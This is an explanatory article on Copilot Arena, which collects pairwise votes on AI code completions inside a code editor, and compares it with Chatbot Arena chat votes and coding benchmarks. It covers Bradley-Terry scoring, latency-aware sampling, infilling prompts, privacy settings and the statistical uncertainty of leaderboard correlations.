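# Comparing AI models inside real work and in standalone chat: Copilot Arena and other in-workflow votes

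## Voting on chatbots and voting inside a task

One of the most influential ways to compare AI language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, is a vote in which a person reads answers from two models and picks the better one. Public leaderboards combine millions of these votes into rankings that developers cite and buyers consult. Most of the votes come from websites built for comparing models, but researchers and companies have recently begun to collect them inside the software people use for work, especially code editors.

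A programmer might vote on models both on a comparison website and in her code editor. On the website, she asks for a function that reads dates in several formats. Two unnamed models answer side by side, each with a block of code and some explanation. She votes for the second answer but doesn't use the code. Later, while she is writing a program that imports her company's invoices, the editor offers two ways to fill a gap in a half-written function, one above the other. She presses one key to accept the upper suggestion or another to accept the lower, and the code she accepts becomes part of her file. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code that collects votes in this way.

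A user's choice on the website is a chat vote, and a user's choice in the editor, where the work happens, is an in-workflow vote. In either place, a battle is one comparison of two models' outputs on the same input. Other "arenas" have since applied the method to answers about scientific literature and, with *DSArena* (2026), to complete data-science reports.

### How Arena gathers a chat vote

The standard procedure for chat votes comes from Chatbot Arena, a free website that opened in April 2023 and is now called Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of how developers can gain an advantage on the site, recounts that the site grew out of LMSYS, a collaboration between several universities. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they ask people to compare answers instead of marking them because a large crowd of strangers will not share a marking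 scheme, but each person can say which of two answers they like better.

A visitor types any prompt, and the site draws two models and shows their answers side by side, without names. It pairs models of similar strength more often because comparing them is more informative. A visitor who can't yet decide may keep talking to both models, but the average conversation in the early data had only 1.3 turns. The visitor then votes for one answer or presses "tie" or "both are bad", and the site reveals the names only after the vote.

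Arena's *How It Works* still describes much the same sequence. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the models' names appear count towards the rankings, and the site draws new models after every vote, even within one chat. Visitors can also compare two models they choose by name, but those votes don't count towards the leaderboard. Arena discards some of the remaining votes before computing scores. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists filters for prompts that try to make a model identify itself, for heavily repeated prompts and for voters with statistically abnormal patterns.

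In 2026 Arena brought its chat vote somewhat closer to ordinary use. Since March it has turned 10% of its direct chats, in which a visitor talks to a single model, into battles between two randomly drawn models, and the resulting votes have counted since May. These battles start mid-conversation, and their prompts are longer, harder and more often about code. They also introduced two biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left (position bias), and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model used earlier in the conversation. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the scores.

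Chiang and colleagues had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people by January 2024. By 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) had grown to 9.2 million votes, covering 427 models.

### From votes to scores

Raw win rates would make a poor ranking, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look strong. Arena and Copilot Arena both use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that takes the opponent into account. It gives each AI model $m$ a strength $\xi_m$, and the chance that $m$ beats another model $m'$ depends only on the difference between their strengths:

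$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_m - \xi_{m'})}}$$

A computer then searches for the set of strengths that makes the recorded votes most probable. Only the differences between strengths matter, so Chiang and colleagues set one model's strength to zero and measure the others relative to it. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss, as Arena explained in December 2023 when it stopped using running Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Elo ratings change after each game because players improve or decline. A language model with fixed weights doesn't change, so the order of the votes should not matter, and the calculation can use all of them at once.

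Strengths in this formula are in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds. If one model is 0.5 logits stronger than another, its chance of winning is $1/(1 + e^{-0.5})$, or about 62%.

Leaderboards show the same information on a scale that chess players would recognise, where a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_m - R_{m'})/400}}$$

Multiplying logits by 400/ln(10), about 173.7, and adding any convenient constant converts them to points. Ascent Stats' *Converting Bradley-Terry model parameters to Elo ratings* derives this conversion for climbing competitions. The gap of 0.5 logits becomes 87 points, and the second formula again gives 62%. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil call Arena's rescaling purely cosmetic and describe it as multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000. This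 matches the 400-point formula if the strengths are base-10 instead of natural logarithms. A score of 1,500 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another score.

The point gaps at the top of the table are now small. On 22 November 2026, Arena ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points, Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tenth with 1,501. Counting a tie as half a win, the seven-point gap between first and second gives the leader a 51% chance of winning a battle, and the 26-point gap between first and tenth gives it about 54%.

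Because gaps like these can be smaller than the margin of error, Arena prints a "rank spread" beside each rank, which runs from the model's best possible rank to its worst. The best is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above that model's interval. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of that model's interval. Two models tie if their spreads overlap.

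More votes narrow the intervals, but a model's single strength score is still an average over the people who voted and the prompts they typed. Chiang and colleagues note that the estimates remain statistically sound even where real win rates depart from the formula, provided the margins of error are calculated in a suitably robust way. The estimates still describe the average for that particular crowd. A model that writes good explanations but fills gaps in code badly could therefore lead on a website and trail in an editor without either ranking being wrong.

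### Adjusting scores and comparing leaderboards

Presentation wins some votes. Style control tries to separate its effect from that of content by adding features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry calculation. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang used length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. They divided the difference in length between the two answers by their combined length, so a gap of 20 tokens (the word fragments that models process) counts much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The calculation estimates a weight for each feature along with the strength of each model. The gap between two models' adjusted scores then predicts the vote when their answers are similar in length and format.

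Length mattered far more than the other features. After the adjustment, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of 2024, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. Li and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting for length may also remove some real quality, because an answer that reasons through a problem is often both longer and more likely to be right. In an editor, a few lines of code can still vary in length, but they have no headings or bold type to influence votes.

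To compare two leaderboards, researchers usually report a rank correlation. Spearman's coefficient, the usual choice, runs from -1 for exactly opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. For $n$ models without ties it is

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s ranks on the two lists. With ten models, swapping the top two lowers the coefficient only from 1 to 0.99. Moving the last model to first place, and everyone else down by one, lowers it to 0.45. So with few models a single outlier can do a great deal to the result. The coefficient also ignores the size of the gaps: a swap between neighbours costs the same whether voters can barely tell the two models apart or strongly prefer one of them.

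### What differs between the website and the editor

The programmer's two votes differ first in the task. On the website she made up a question, perhaps to see what the models would do with it, whereas in the editor the question came from her work. Plenty of visitors to Arena do bring real problems, and Chiang and colleagues left the prompt open so that the questions would resemble real use. But those questions range well beyond programming. On a conference poster, Chiang and colleagues put coding at 19% of 1.5 million votes. The voters differ too, since anyone can vote on the website, while voting in the editor is limited to people who write code and have installed the tool.

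The models also receive different input. A prompt on the website contains only what the visitor typed or pasted, and Chi and colleagues found code in just 40% of Chatbot Arena's coding prompts. In the editor, the models receive the code around the cursor, including its variable names, conventions and unfinished parts. The website shows two full replies, often with explanations, while the editor shows two fragments that have to fit into a file.

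A delay of a few seconds matters little on a website that someone visits to compare models, but it breaks concentration in the middle of a line of code. Chi and colleagues found that users became less likely to accept either suggestion as the delay grew. A bad choice also matters more inside a task. If the programmer picks the worse answer in the morning, she is left with a fault in the invoice program, whereas the same mistake in the evening has no consequences for her. That ought to make her more careful when she votes during her work, but she may also be hastier, because she wants to get on with the work and the vote is only a by-product of pressing a key.

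Moving a vote from a website to an editor changes all of these conditions at once, so a difference between the two rankings does not by itself show which condition caused it.

### Three meanings of "better"

Both kinds of vote record only which output a person prefers at the time, which is the simplest meaning of "better". These preferences are informative. Chiang and colleagues found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters, which would not happen if people were voting at random or merely rewarding charm. The experts, though, were also judging answers without any later results.

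A model can also be better in the sense that it gets the task done, which here means that the invoices import correctly. Static benchmarks try to measure this with fixed sets of problems that a computer scores automatically, usually by running tests on the code. Tests catch code that reads well but doesn't work. They can also be too strict. A slightly wrong suggestion fails a test even though it may save a programmer most of the typing, which is why Chi and colleagues argue for votes.

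The third meaning is sustained usefulness, the benefit a person gets from a model over repeated use, in work finished, time saved and results that last. Over weeks, the programmer learns whether the code she accepted into the invoice program survives unchanged or a colleague has to rewrite it. She may finish earlier, or she may spend the time she saved on checking. A single vote comes too early to include any of this. Chi and colleagues warn against treating preference as the only measure of quality, and they propose future work to track how long accepted code persists.

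Satisfaction, which the poster by Chiang and colleagues names as the ultimate measure, cannot simply stand in for all three, because people's standards change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1% over the whole period. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend, so people kept their order of preference even as they became harder to please. The study controlled for the language, type and difficulty of the prompts, but its data did not include the prompts themselves, so some drift in what people asked could remain.

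Across the whole site, the average model of August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against the average model of May 2023, a very large improvement in preference. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes rose slightly over the same period, from 19.4% to 20.6%. Bradley-Terry scores only measure models relative to one another, so they can rise by hundreds of points without users becoming more satisfied.

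Two questions remain about votes cast during work. Do they change the rankings, and if so, does the change bring the rankings closer to sustained usefulness? Comparing leaderboards, allowing for chance, can answer the first question. The second requires evidence from after the vote about what happened to the work and the person doing it. Working in an editor might change the rankings simply by making people impatient with slow models, and that impatience may or may not be a good guide to what helps them over a month.

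## How Copilot Arena collects votes in a code editor

### From a pause to a keystroke

When the programmer writing the invoice function stops typing for half a second, the Copilot Arena extension automatically sends her current file to a server, which gets a completion for the cursor position from each of two models. The server accepts up to 8,000 tokens of the file, which is enough for nearly all users' files according to Chi and colleagues. Each completion can be at most 20 lines long unless she changes the limit. If she continues typing, the extension keeps both completions and tries to reuse them where they still fit.

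The extension holds back the faster model's answer until the slower one is ready. Otherwise a user might accept whichever came first, and the vote would partly measure speed. Both suggestions then appear as "ghost text", a faint preview that is not yet part of the file. They are stacked in random order, without the models' names. Chi and colleagues based this layout on Git Diff, a tool programmers use to compare two versions of a file. A normal suggestion continues the line the user is writing, so only the new part of that line is faint. In pilot tests, it was confusing to show the top suggestion this way and the bottom one entirely in ghost text, so the extension repeats the whole first line in both.

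Tab inserts the upper suggestion, and Shift-Tab inserts the lower one. The extension counts this as a vote for the model that wrote the accepted code, and only then reveals both models' names. If neither suggestion is good, the programmer keeps typing and casts no vote. She also can't record a tie, which the comparison website allows. Arena acknowledged this difference when it published the first results in November 2024.

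Users sometimes see only one suggestion. If both models write the same code, the extension shows a single copy, and if one model returns nothing, it shows only the other's suggestion. Chi and colleagues don't explain how the ranking treats an accepted suggestion that was shown alone. Leaving out identical answers would exaggerate the difference between models that often agree. For example, if two models write the same code half the time and users prefer the first model in 60% of the remaining cases, its win rate would be 60%. Counting each identical pair as a tie, worth half a win to each model, would lower that rate to 55%.

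The extension has a second feature that works more like a chat vote. The programmer highlights code, types an instruction, and compares two proposed edits in side-by-side panels. Arena ranked models on these edits in a separate leaderboard, which started with about 3,000 votes on six models. The median instruction was only 34 characters long, so the models had to infer most of the request from the highlighted code.

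### Choosing pairs without a long wait

Because Copilot Arena shows two suggestions at once, every user waits for the slower model. In their first results, Chi and colleagues reported median delays of 0.55 seconds for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.29 seconds for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the server chose every pair of models with equal probability, slow models would delay a large share of the suggestions, and users accept fewer suggestions when they have to wait.

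The server therefore favours fast pairs. For each pair of models, Chi and colleagues use past data to estimate how long the slower of the two will take. They model this time as log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, so most waits are short but a few are very long. If the logarithm has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the median wait is $e^{\mu}$ and the average wait is $e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2}$. A pair with a median wait of one second and $\sigma = 1$ has an average wait of about 1.65 seconds, because the few long waits raise the average.

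Each pair $a$ also has an adjustable score $s_a$, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(\text{pair } a) = \frac{e^{s_a/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{s_b/\tau}}$$

The denominator sums over all pairs of models, and ten models make 45 pairs. A computer adjusts the scores step by step to reduce the average wait across all draws, so fast pairs get higher scores than slow ones.

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the scores influence the draw. If three pairs scored 2, 0 and −2, a temperature of 1 would give them probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%. A temperature of 5 would give about 47%, 32% and 21%, and at very high temperatures the three would be almost equally likely. Lowering the temperature shortens waits but concentrates the votes on fewer pairs. Chi and colleagues used values between 5 and 10.

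If the computer fully minimised the average wait, the score of the fastest pair could grow without limit until that pair came up every time, whatever the value of $\tau$. The temperature spreads the draws only if the computer stops adjusting the scores while they are still moderate, which is presumably what happened in practice.

The method reduced the median wait to 1.07 seconds, from 1.61 seconds when all pairs were drawn equally often. Chatbot Arena also draws some pairs more often than others, but it favours closely matched models instead of fast ones. Favouring fast models does not in itself raise their scores, because the Bradley-Terry model accounts for each opponent's strength. However, slow models appear in fewer votes and therefore have wider margins of error. Every model still took part in at least 2,000 votes.

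### Getting chat models to fill a gap

In the editor, a model often has to write code that fits between existing lines. Chi and colleagues report in the workshop version that 65% of Copilot Arena's data had code both before and after the cursor. DeepSeek's coding model and Mistral's Codestral were specially trained for this infilling, and the extension used their developers' infilling interfaces. Most of the other models were chat models, which are trained to write from left to right and to answer a request with a readable block of code.

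Suppose the programmer's file contains this function, with the cursor at the black mark:

```python
def total_due(items):
    total = 0
    for item in items:
        total += ▮
    return total
```

The missing piece is `item.price * item.quantity`. A chat model might instead return a tidy snippet:

```python
total += item.price * item.quantity
return total
```

Inserting this at the cursor produces a second `return` statement and the line `total += total += item.price * item.quantity`, which Python cannot run. The model's calculation is right, but the programmer can't use the result. Chi and colleagues found that most failures came from formatting errors or repeated code like this, and few from faulty logic.

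Their solution allows the repetition and then removes it. The prompt tells the model to start by repeating some of the code before the gap, and to finish by repeating some of the code after it:

```python
    for item in items:
        total += item.price * item.quantity
    return total
```

The software then deletes every part of the answer that is already in the file, and the extension suggests what remains, `item.price * item.quantity`.

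Chi and colleagues tested the method on 1,640 programming exercises, each with a random stretch of code removed. They measured how often a model's first attempt passed the exercise's automatic tests. The results for five of the nine models, with the code before the gap placed first in the prompt, show how uneven the benefit was:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Repeat and trim |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.1% | 73.0% |
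| GPT-4o | 60.7% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.0% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.4% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.9% | 42.9% |

Across all nine models and four ways of arranging the prompt, the method improved 33 of the 36 results. The other three, all from Gemini models, declined. With this arrangement, Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from first under the ordinary prompt to fifth under the new one, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from third to first. Gemini 1.5 Pro improved from 59.9% to 65.9% when the prompt showed the code after the gap first. A model's apparent skill at infilling therefore depends partly on the prompt chosen for it, and a different prompt could have changed some models' leaderboard positions.

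Some completions were still badly formatted. In an earlier test with the same setup, Chi and colleagues found that the method raised the share of correctly formatted completions from 67% to 83% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 18% to 57% for GPT-4o-mini. These tests may be harder than ordinary use, since Copilot Arena reports that the team found no significant formatting problems when it checked the collected data by hand.

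Chi and colleagues checked this more directly by running DeepSeek's model through both its infilling interface and the chat interface with the new prompt, then comparing the votes. The model had a Bradley-Terry strength of 0.07 through infilling and 0.06 through chat, and they conclude that the method roughly recovers its infilling ability. But DeepSeek withdrew the model before many people had voted on the chat version, and the 95% interval for that version ran from −0.04 to 0.15. The strengths of all ten models in the main ranking ran only from −0.15 to 0.07, so the prompt could have lowered the model's rank by several places without this test detecting it.

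On the last published leaderboard, Chi and colleagues list the infilling version of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-Coder at 998 points and the chat version at 950, and the margins of error do not overlap. The versions may also differ in size or training, so the prompt may not explain the whole gap. Still, a chat model's low score in Copilot Arena may partly reflect how hard it is to use the model for completions. The score is useful for choosing a completion model, but it is a weaker measure of how well the model writes code in general.

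### How close this comes to ordinary use

Chi and colleagues present Copilot Arena as a test with real users, real tasks and a realistic environment. The users and tasks were real. People wrote their own code for their own reasons, and the suggestions they accepted went into their files. Some of that code was hardly professional work. One published example is a short program that prints "Hello World" and asks for the user's name. But Chi and colleagues chose their examples partly for brevity, so the examples are weak evidence of how common such exercises were.

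Chi and colleagues acknowledge that Copilot Arena's two suggestions and slower responses do "not perfectly mirror" tools such as GitHub Copilot, a widely used assistant that normally shows one suggestion at a time. In their April 2025 summary, they still list these interface differences as future work.

With an ordinary assistant, a programmer decides whether to accept a single suggestion. In Copilot Arena, she also has to read a second one and choose between them. The median vote came seven seconds after the suggestions appeared. A model that usually loses by a small margin would rank low, even if users would have accepted most of its suggestions when shown alone. The votes are therefore better evidence of which suggestion is stronger than of whether either one helps.

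Copilot Arena also departs from ordinary use by holding back the faster suggestion until the slower one is ready. In a battle between Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both suggestions would typically appear after more than two seconds, while a programmer using Gemini 1.5 Flash alone would see its suggestions in about half a second. Equal waiting times make the comparison of the code fairer, but they hide a difference in speed that the programmer would notice all day.

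She also gets a new pair of models with each suggestion. Someone who uses a single assistant for a month can learn where it tends to go wrong and when to ignore it. Copilot Arena's users had little chance to learn this, because they found out which models had written the suggestions only after voting, and the next pair could be different. This is a serious limitation for judging long-term usefulness, since part of a tool's value may come from knowing how it tends to behave.

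Even with these limits, the votes are at least as relevant as chat votes for choosing a completion model, because programmers cast them while writing code. But they measure which of two suggestions a programmer prefers when both arrive together and the models have only the code in one file to work from, which is narrower than the phrase "in the wild" suggests.

### Who voted, and what they shared

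Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the extension with the creators of Chatbot Arena, according to the university's *Copilot Arena Helps Rank Real-World LLM Coding Abilities*. They advertised it in open-source communities and offered it free in Visual Studio Code's extension store. Users were not paid to vote. Willison, in *Codestral 25.01*, describes the arrangement as free access to models in exchange for usage data and votes. Users had to switch off any other completion tool first, which probably deterred some people who were happy with theirs. The extension could not include GitHub Copilot itself because outside developers had no access to the model behind it.

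For the first leaderboard, which covered 16 October to 11 November 2024, Chi and colleagues collected over 10,000 votes on nine models from 833 people, of whom between 200 and 250 used the extension on a given day. Their February 2025 preprint covers three months and reports 11,604 votes on ten models from 1,642 users. The preprint does not explain why the number of users nearly doubled while the number of votes rose so little. Its total may leave out some votes that the earlier one included.

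Based on the preprint's figures, the average user cast about seven votes in three months. That is enough to compare models when pooled across users, but far too few to trace how one person's opinion of a model changes with experience. Participation continued to grow, and by April 2025 Chi and colleagues counted over 11,000 downloads and 25,000 battles. Mistral and a smaller company, Inception, had used the extension to test new coding models before releasing them.

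Voting in a code editor exposes more of a user's work than voting in a chat does, because the models need to see the user's own code. By default, the researchers collected this code for their studies. Users could instead choose "Debug", which let the researchers keep the code only to fix bugs, or "Private", which stopped them from logging it. Under every setting, the extension sent the current file to the researchers' server, which passed it to the companies that ran the models. The extension also recorded each vote with a user ID, the file type, text lengths, delays and each model's position on the screen.

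Many employers would not allow their programmers to send company code to a research server, so programmers who work on confidential commercial software are probably underrepresented among Copilot Arena's voters, although Chi and colleagues did not measure this. Privacy also limits what outsiders can examine, because the researchers released only a small set of code examples with the preprint, after two of them had checked it for sensitive information. They promised to publish more over time.

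### Publication and current status

The work appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2025. The published abstract by Chi and colleagues gives the same totals as the preprint but changes one claim. The preprint's abstract attributed the differences between Copilot Arena and other rankings to a "more realistic" mix of data and tasks. The conference version calls the mix "unique", a word already used in the body of the preprint. The new wording is easier to defend because the data plainly differ from those of other tests, while calling them more realistic requires knowing how closely the volunteers' code resembles programming work in general.

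The conference's website also has the abstract under another name, *EvalX*, without explanation. This version has the same figures and a promise that the team "will open-source" the system. The future tense would fit a version prepared for anonymous review, in which a well-known product name could identify the team.

The leaderboard no longer appears to be active. The last update to Chi and colleagues' page, on 29 May 2025, brought the total to 32,101 votes and 14 models. The page was still online with the same date at least two months later. Copilot Arena was not among the ten current arenas that Arena named when it released its historical data in 2026, and it was not in Arena's leaderboard menu in late November 2026. None of these pages includes a closure notice or shows whether the extension still offers suggestions to people who have it installed. Chi and colleagues published the extension's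 source code, so another group could revive the method.

Arena has since moved to larger programming tasks. According to its changelog, it now ranks models on building web applications and, since June 2026, on agent sessions, in which a model carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a terminal and a file editor. The models on the last Copilot Arena leaderboard are now old. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which shared first place there, ranked 245th of 427 in the software category of Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026.

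## How Copilot Arena's rankings compare with chat votes and benchmarks

### Ten models from 2024

The ranking that Chi and colleagues analyse in most detail comes from 11,604 votes they collected over three months. The ten models in the table below all date from 2024, so the results are historical, but they are still useful for comparing ways of ranking. The last column ranks the same models by their place on Chatbot Arena's coding leaderboard, which uses only chat votes on programming prompts.

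| Model | Score | 95% interval | Copilot Arena rank | Chatbot Arena coding rank |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek Coder | 0.07 | 0.04 to 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.09 | 1 | 1 |
| Codestral | 0.00 | −0.02 to 0.02 | 2 | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.04 | −0.07 to −0.01 | 3 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −0.04 | −0.06 to −0.01 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.05 | −0.08 to −0.02 | 3 | 3 |
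| GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.03 | 4 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.07 | −0.10 to −0.04 | 4 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | −0.13 | −0.16 to −0.10 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.15 | −0.19 to −0.12 | 9 | 4 |

The scores are Bradley-Terry strengths, measured relative to Codestral. To find the margins of error, Chi and colleagues randomly resampled the votes 100 times and recalculated the scores each time. Each model's rank is the best that these margins allow, as in Arena's rank spreads. Five models in the middle have heavily overlapping margins and share ranks 3 and 4, and the bottom two share rank 9.

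The scores in the table span only 0.22. Under Chi and colleagues' published formula, the top model would beat the bottom one in about 55% of battles. However, their confidence intervals are less than half as wide as that formula would produce with a few thousand votes per model. This suggests that the scores are base-10 logarithms of the odds, which would put the top model's win rate at about 62%. Either way, the differences are small, partly because users tend to accept the upper suggestion whichever model wrote it, which brings the scores closer together.

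Chi and colleagues also recalculated the ranking with style control, using completion length and model delay as the features. A few models in the middle changed places, but none changed tiers.

### How closely the leaderboards agree

Chi and colleagues compared their ranking with two leaderboards of chat votes and three static benchmarks that test Python code. LiveCodeBench uses programming-contest problems, BigCodeBench uses practical tasks that require software libraries, and LiveBench is designed to exclude questions that models may have seen in training. The intervals in the last column are approximate and come from the calculation below.

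| Leaderboard | Models in common | Rank correlation with Copilot Arena | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chatbot Arena, coding | 9 | 0.62 | −0.07 to 0.91 |
| Chatbot Arena, general | 9 | 0.48 | −0.27 to 0.87 |
| LiveBench | 9 | 0.10 | −0.60 to 0.72 |
| LiveCodeBench | 9 | −0.10 | −0.72 to 0.60 |
| BigCodeBench | 8 | −0.15 | −0.77 to 0.62 |

Qwen 2.5 Coder's rank varied most. It shared last place in the editor but came second on LiveBench, third on LiveCodeBench and joint first on BigCodeBench. Chat voters also ranked it low, eighth for coding and ninth overall. GPT-4o-mini also shared last place in the editor, but it was third on Chatbot Arena's general leaderboard and joint fourth for coding. Gemini 1.5 Flash was joint third in the editor and last in chat votes on coding. Codestral came second in the editor but eighth on LiveCodeBench.

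Some of the published rank changes look larger than they are because many models share a rank in Copilot Arena. Chi and colleagues list Llama 3.1 70B as falling five places, from fourth in Copilot Arena to ninth on LiveBench. By score, though, it was seventh in Copilot Arena among the nine models on both lists, so it fell two places. Shared ranks also affect the correlations. Breaking Copilot Arena's ties by score lowers the coefficient of 0.62 to about 0.5.

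### How much of the difference could be chance

In their April 2025 summary, Chi and colleagues call their rankings "significantly different" from those of benchmarks and chat votes. They do not report a significance test for the correlations. A standard way to put a margin of error around a correlation $r$ is to convert it to a scale on which its errors roughly follow a bell curve:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

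For $r = 0.62$, $z$ is 0.725. With $n = 10$ models, the standard error is $1/\sqrt{7}$, or 0.378, and going 1.96 standard errors either side gives a range for $z$ from −0.016 to 1.466. Converted back to correlations, that is about −0.02 to 0.90. But Codestral was missing from both Chatbot Arena leaderboards, so the comparison covers only nine models, and the interval widens to between −0.07 and 0.91. The method is only approximate for rank correlations with so few models, and if anything it makes the intervals too narrow.

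These intervals treat the models as a sample of all the models someone might compare. Under that assumption, the results are compatible with anything from almost no relation between editor votes and chat votes on code to very close agreement. The interval for LiveCodeBench overlaps heavily with the one for chat votes, so the finding that Copilot Arena's rankings are closer to chat votes than to benchmarks is also uncertain.

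A narrower claim is that these particular models rank in a different order, and the uncertainty in that claim comes from the votes. Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.02 above GPT-4o, and each score has a margin of error of about 0.03, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.015. The standard error of the difference is then about $\sqrt{2} \times 0.015 = 0.021$. If the true gap were exactly 0.02, a new set of votes of the same size would put GPT-4o ahead about one time in six. With five models this close together, a second round of voting would probably change the order somewhere.

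On the first Copilot Arena leaderboard, from November 2024, Chi and colleagues ranked Gemini 1.5 Flash at the bottom of the middle tier, behind GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. With three months of data, it was level with the top of that tier. Arena had said at the time of the first leaderboard that positions within a tier were still fluctuating.

Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for much of the disagreement between Copilot Arena's rankings and chat votes. When the correlation with Chatbot Arena's coding leaderboard is recalculated from the published ranks, it rises to about 0.84 without Gemini 1.5 Flash and to 0.98 without GPT-4o-mini as well. The disagreement therefore comes almost entirely from these two small models, and chance may explain a good part of Gemini 1.5 Flash's share. The 0.98 figure doesn't prove near-perfect agreement, because removing the two worst-fitting models will always raise a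 correlation.

GPT-4o-mini is the stronger case. Its interval lies below those of eight other models in Copilot Arena, and it was clearly last in November too. Yet chat voters ranked it above GPT-4o for coding. The way it presented its answers may have helped it in chat. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists Arena's coding scores from September 2025. Without style control, GPT-4o-mini was 8 points ahead of the same version of GPT-4o, but with style control it was 12 points behind. Chi and colleagues don't state which kind of score they used for their comparison.

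Chi and colleagues do not report how the other leaderboards correlate with each other, but this can be calculated from the published ranks. Across the same nine models, Chatbot Arena's coding and general leaderboards correlate at only about 0.55, although both use chat votes from one website. The coding leaderboard's correlation with Copilot Arena is no lower, at 0.62. That figure is therefore weak evidence that the editor itself made a difference, since changing the prompts on the same website can lower the correlation as much.

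The benchmarks, by contrast, agree fairly well with one another, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8. Chat votes on code correlate with them at roughly 0.3 for LiveBench, 0.2 for LiveCodeBench and −0.5 for BigCodeBench. For these models, the main difference is between votes and automatic tests. Copilot Arena's low correlations with benchmarks can't be attributed to voting during work, because chat votes also diverged from the same benchmarks.

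### The explanation from the mix of tasks

Chi and colleagues attribute the differences in ranking to what people ask the models to do. Every input in Copilot Arena contains code, compared with 40% of Chatbot Arena's coding prompts. Infilling makes up 65% of Copilot Arena's data but 2.6% of Chatbot Arena's coding prompts. Chatbot Arena users also ask models to explain code or suggest commands, tasks that don't arise in Copilot Arena's code completion.

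Copilot Arena differs from benchmarks more in its subject matter. Back-end development (the code that runs on a server) accounts for 26% of its data, front-end development (the part users see) for 20%, and algorithm design, the main subject of programming contests, for 18%. The rest is data processing, handling user input, machine learning and games. Just under half of the files are in Python, and the others are in 102 other languages.

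The inputs also differ in length, mainly among the longest ones. A typical Copilot Arena input has about 1,600 characters, compared with 1,400 for a typical Chatbot Arena coding prompt and 2,300 for a typical LiveBench problem. But the longest 5% of Copilot Arena inputs exceed 18,000 characters, compared with 7,800 for Chatbot Arena's coding prompts and between 1,900 and 3,900 for the three benchmarks.

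The material clearly differs, but this can explain the rankings only if programmers also prefer different models for different material. Chi and colleagues tested this on the votes they collected.

### Do preferences change with the task?

They divided the votes into two contrasting groups, such as front-end and back-end work on one side and algorithm design on the other. For each pair of models they calculated how often the first beat the second in each group. If $W_{ij}(X)$ is model $i$'s win rate against model $j$ in the first group and $W_{ij}(\tilde{X})$ its win rate in the second, they counted a substantial change whenever

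$$W_{ij}(X) - W_{ij}(\tilde{X}) > 0.166$$

Suppose one model beats another in 70% of battles over front-end and back-end code but in only 50% over algorithms. The 20-point difference exceeds the threshold, so it counts. Chi and colleagues used raw win rates because Bradley-Terry scores can be unreliable when a group has few votes.

The paper reports 28 changes out of a possible 90 for task type. This counts each pair of models twice, once as a gain for one model and once as a loss for the other, so 14 of 45 pairs changed. The percentages stay the same. The last column below is a rough estimate of how many pairs would pass the threshold by chance if no preference depended on the feature and the votes were spread evenly over the pairs.

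| Feature | Groups compared | Pairs that changed | Share | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Task | Front-end and back-end; algorithm design | 14 | 31.1% | 2–3 |
| Context length | Longest fifth; shortest fifth | 8 | 17.8% | 4 |
| Infilling | Code after the cursor; none | 7 | 15.6% | 0–1 |
| Programming language | All others; Python | 3 | 6.7% | 0–1 |

The threshold cannot by itself separate real effects from noise. Chi and colleagues set it at 0.166 to mark off the top tenth of the changes they observed, and a threshold chosen this way leaves about a tenth of the changes above it even if they are all random. Because every gain has a matching loss, a tenth of the changes corresponds to about a fifth of the pairs, which is close to the 18% total for the four features. Only the uneven spread across the features, not the total, could therefore show whether tasks matter.

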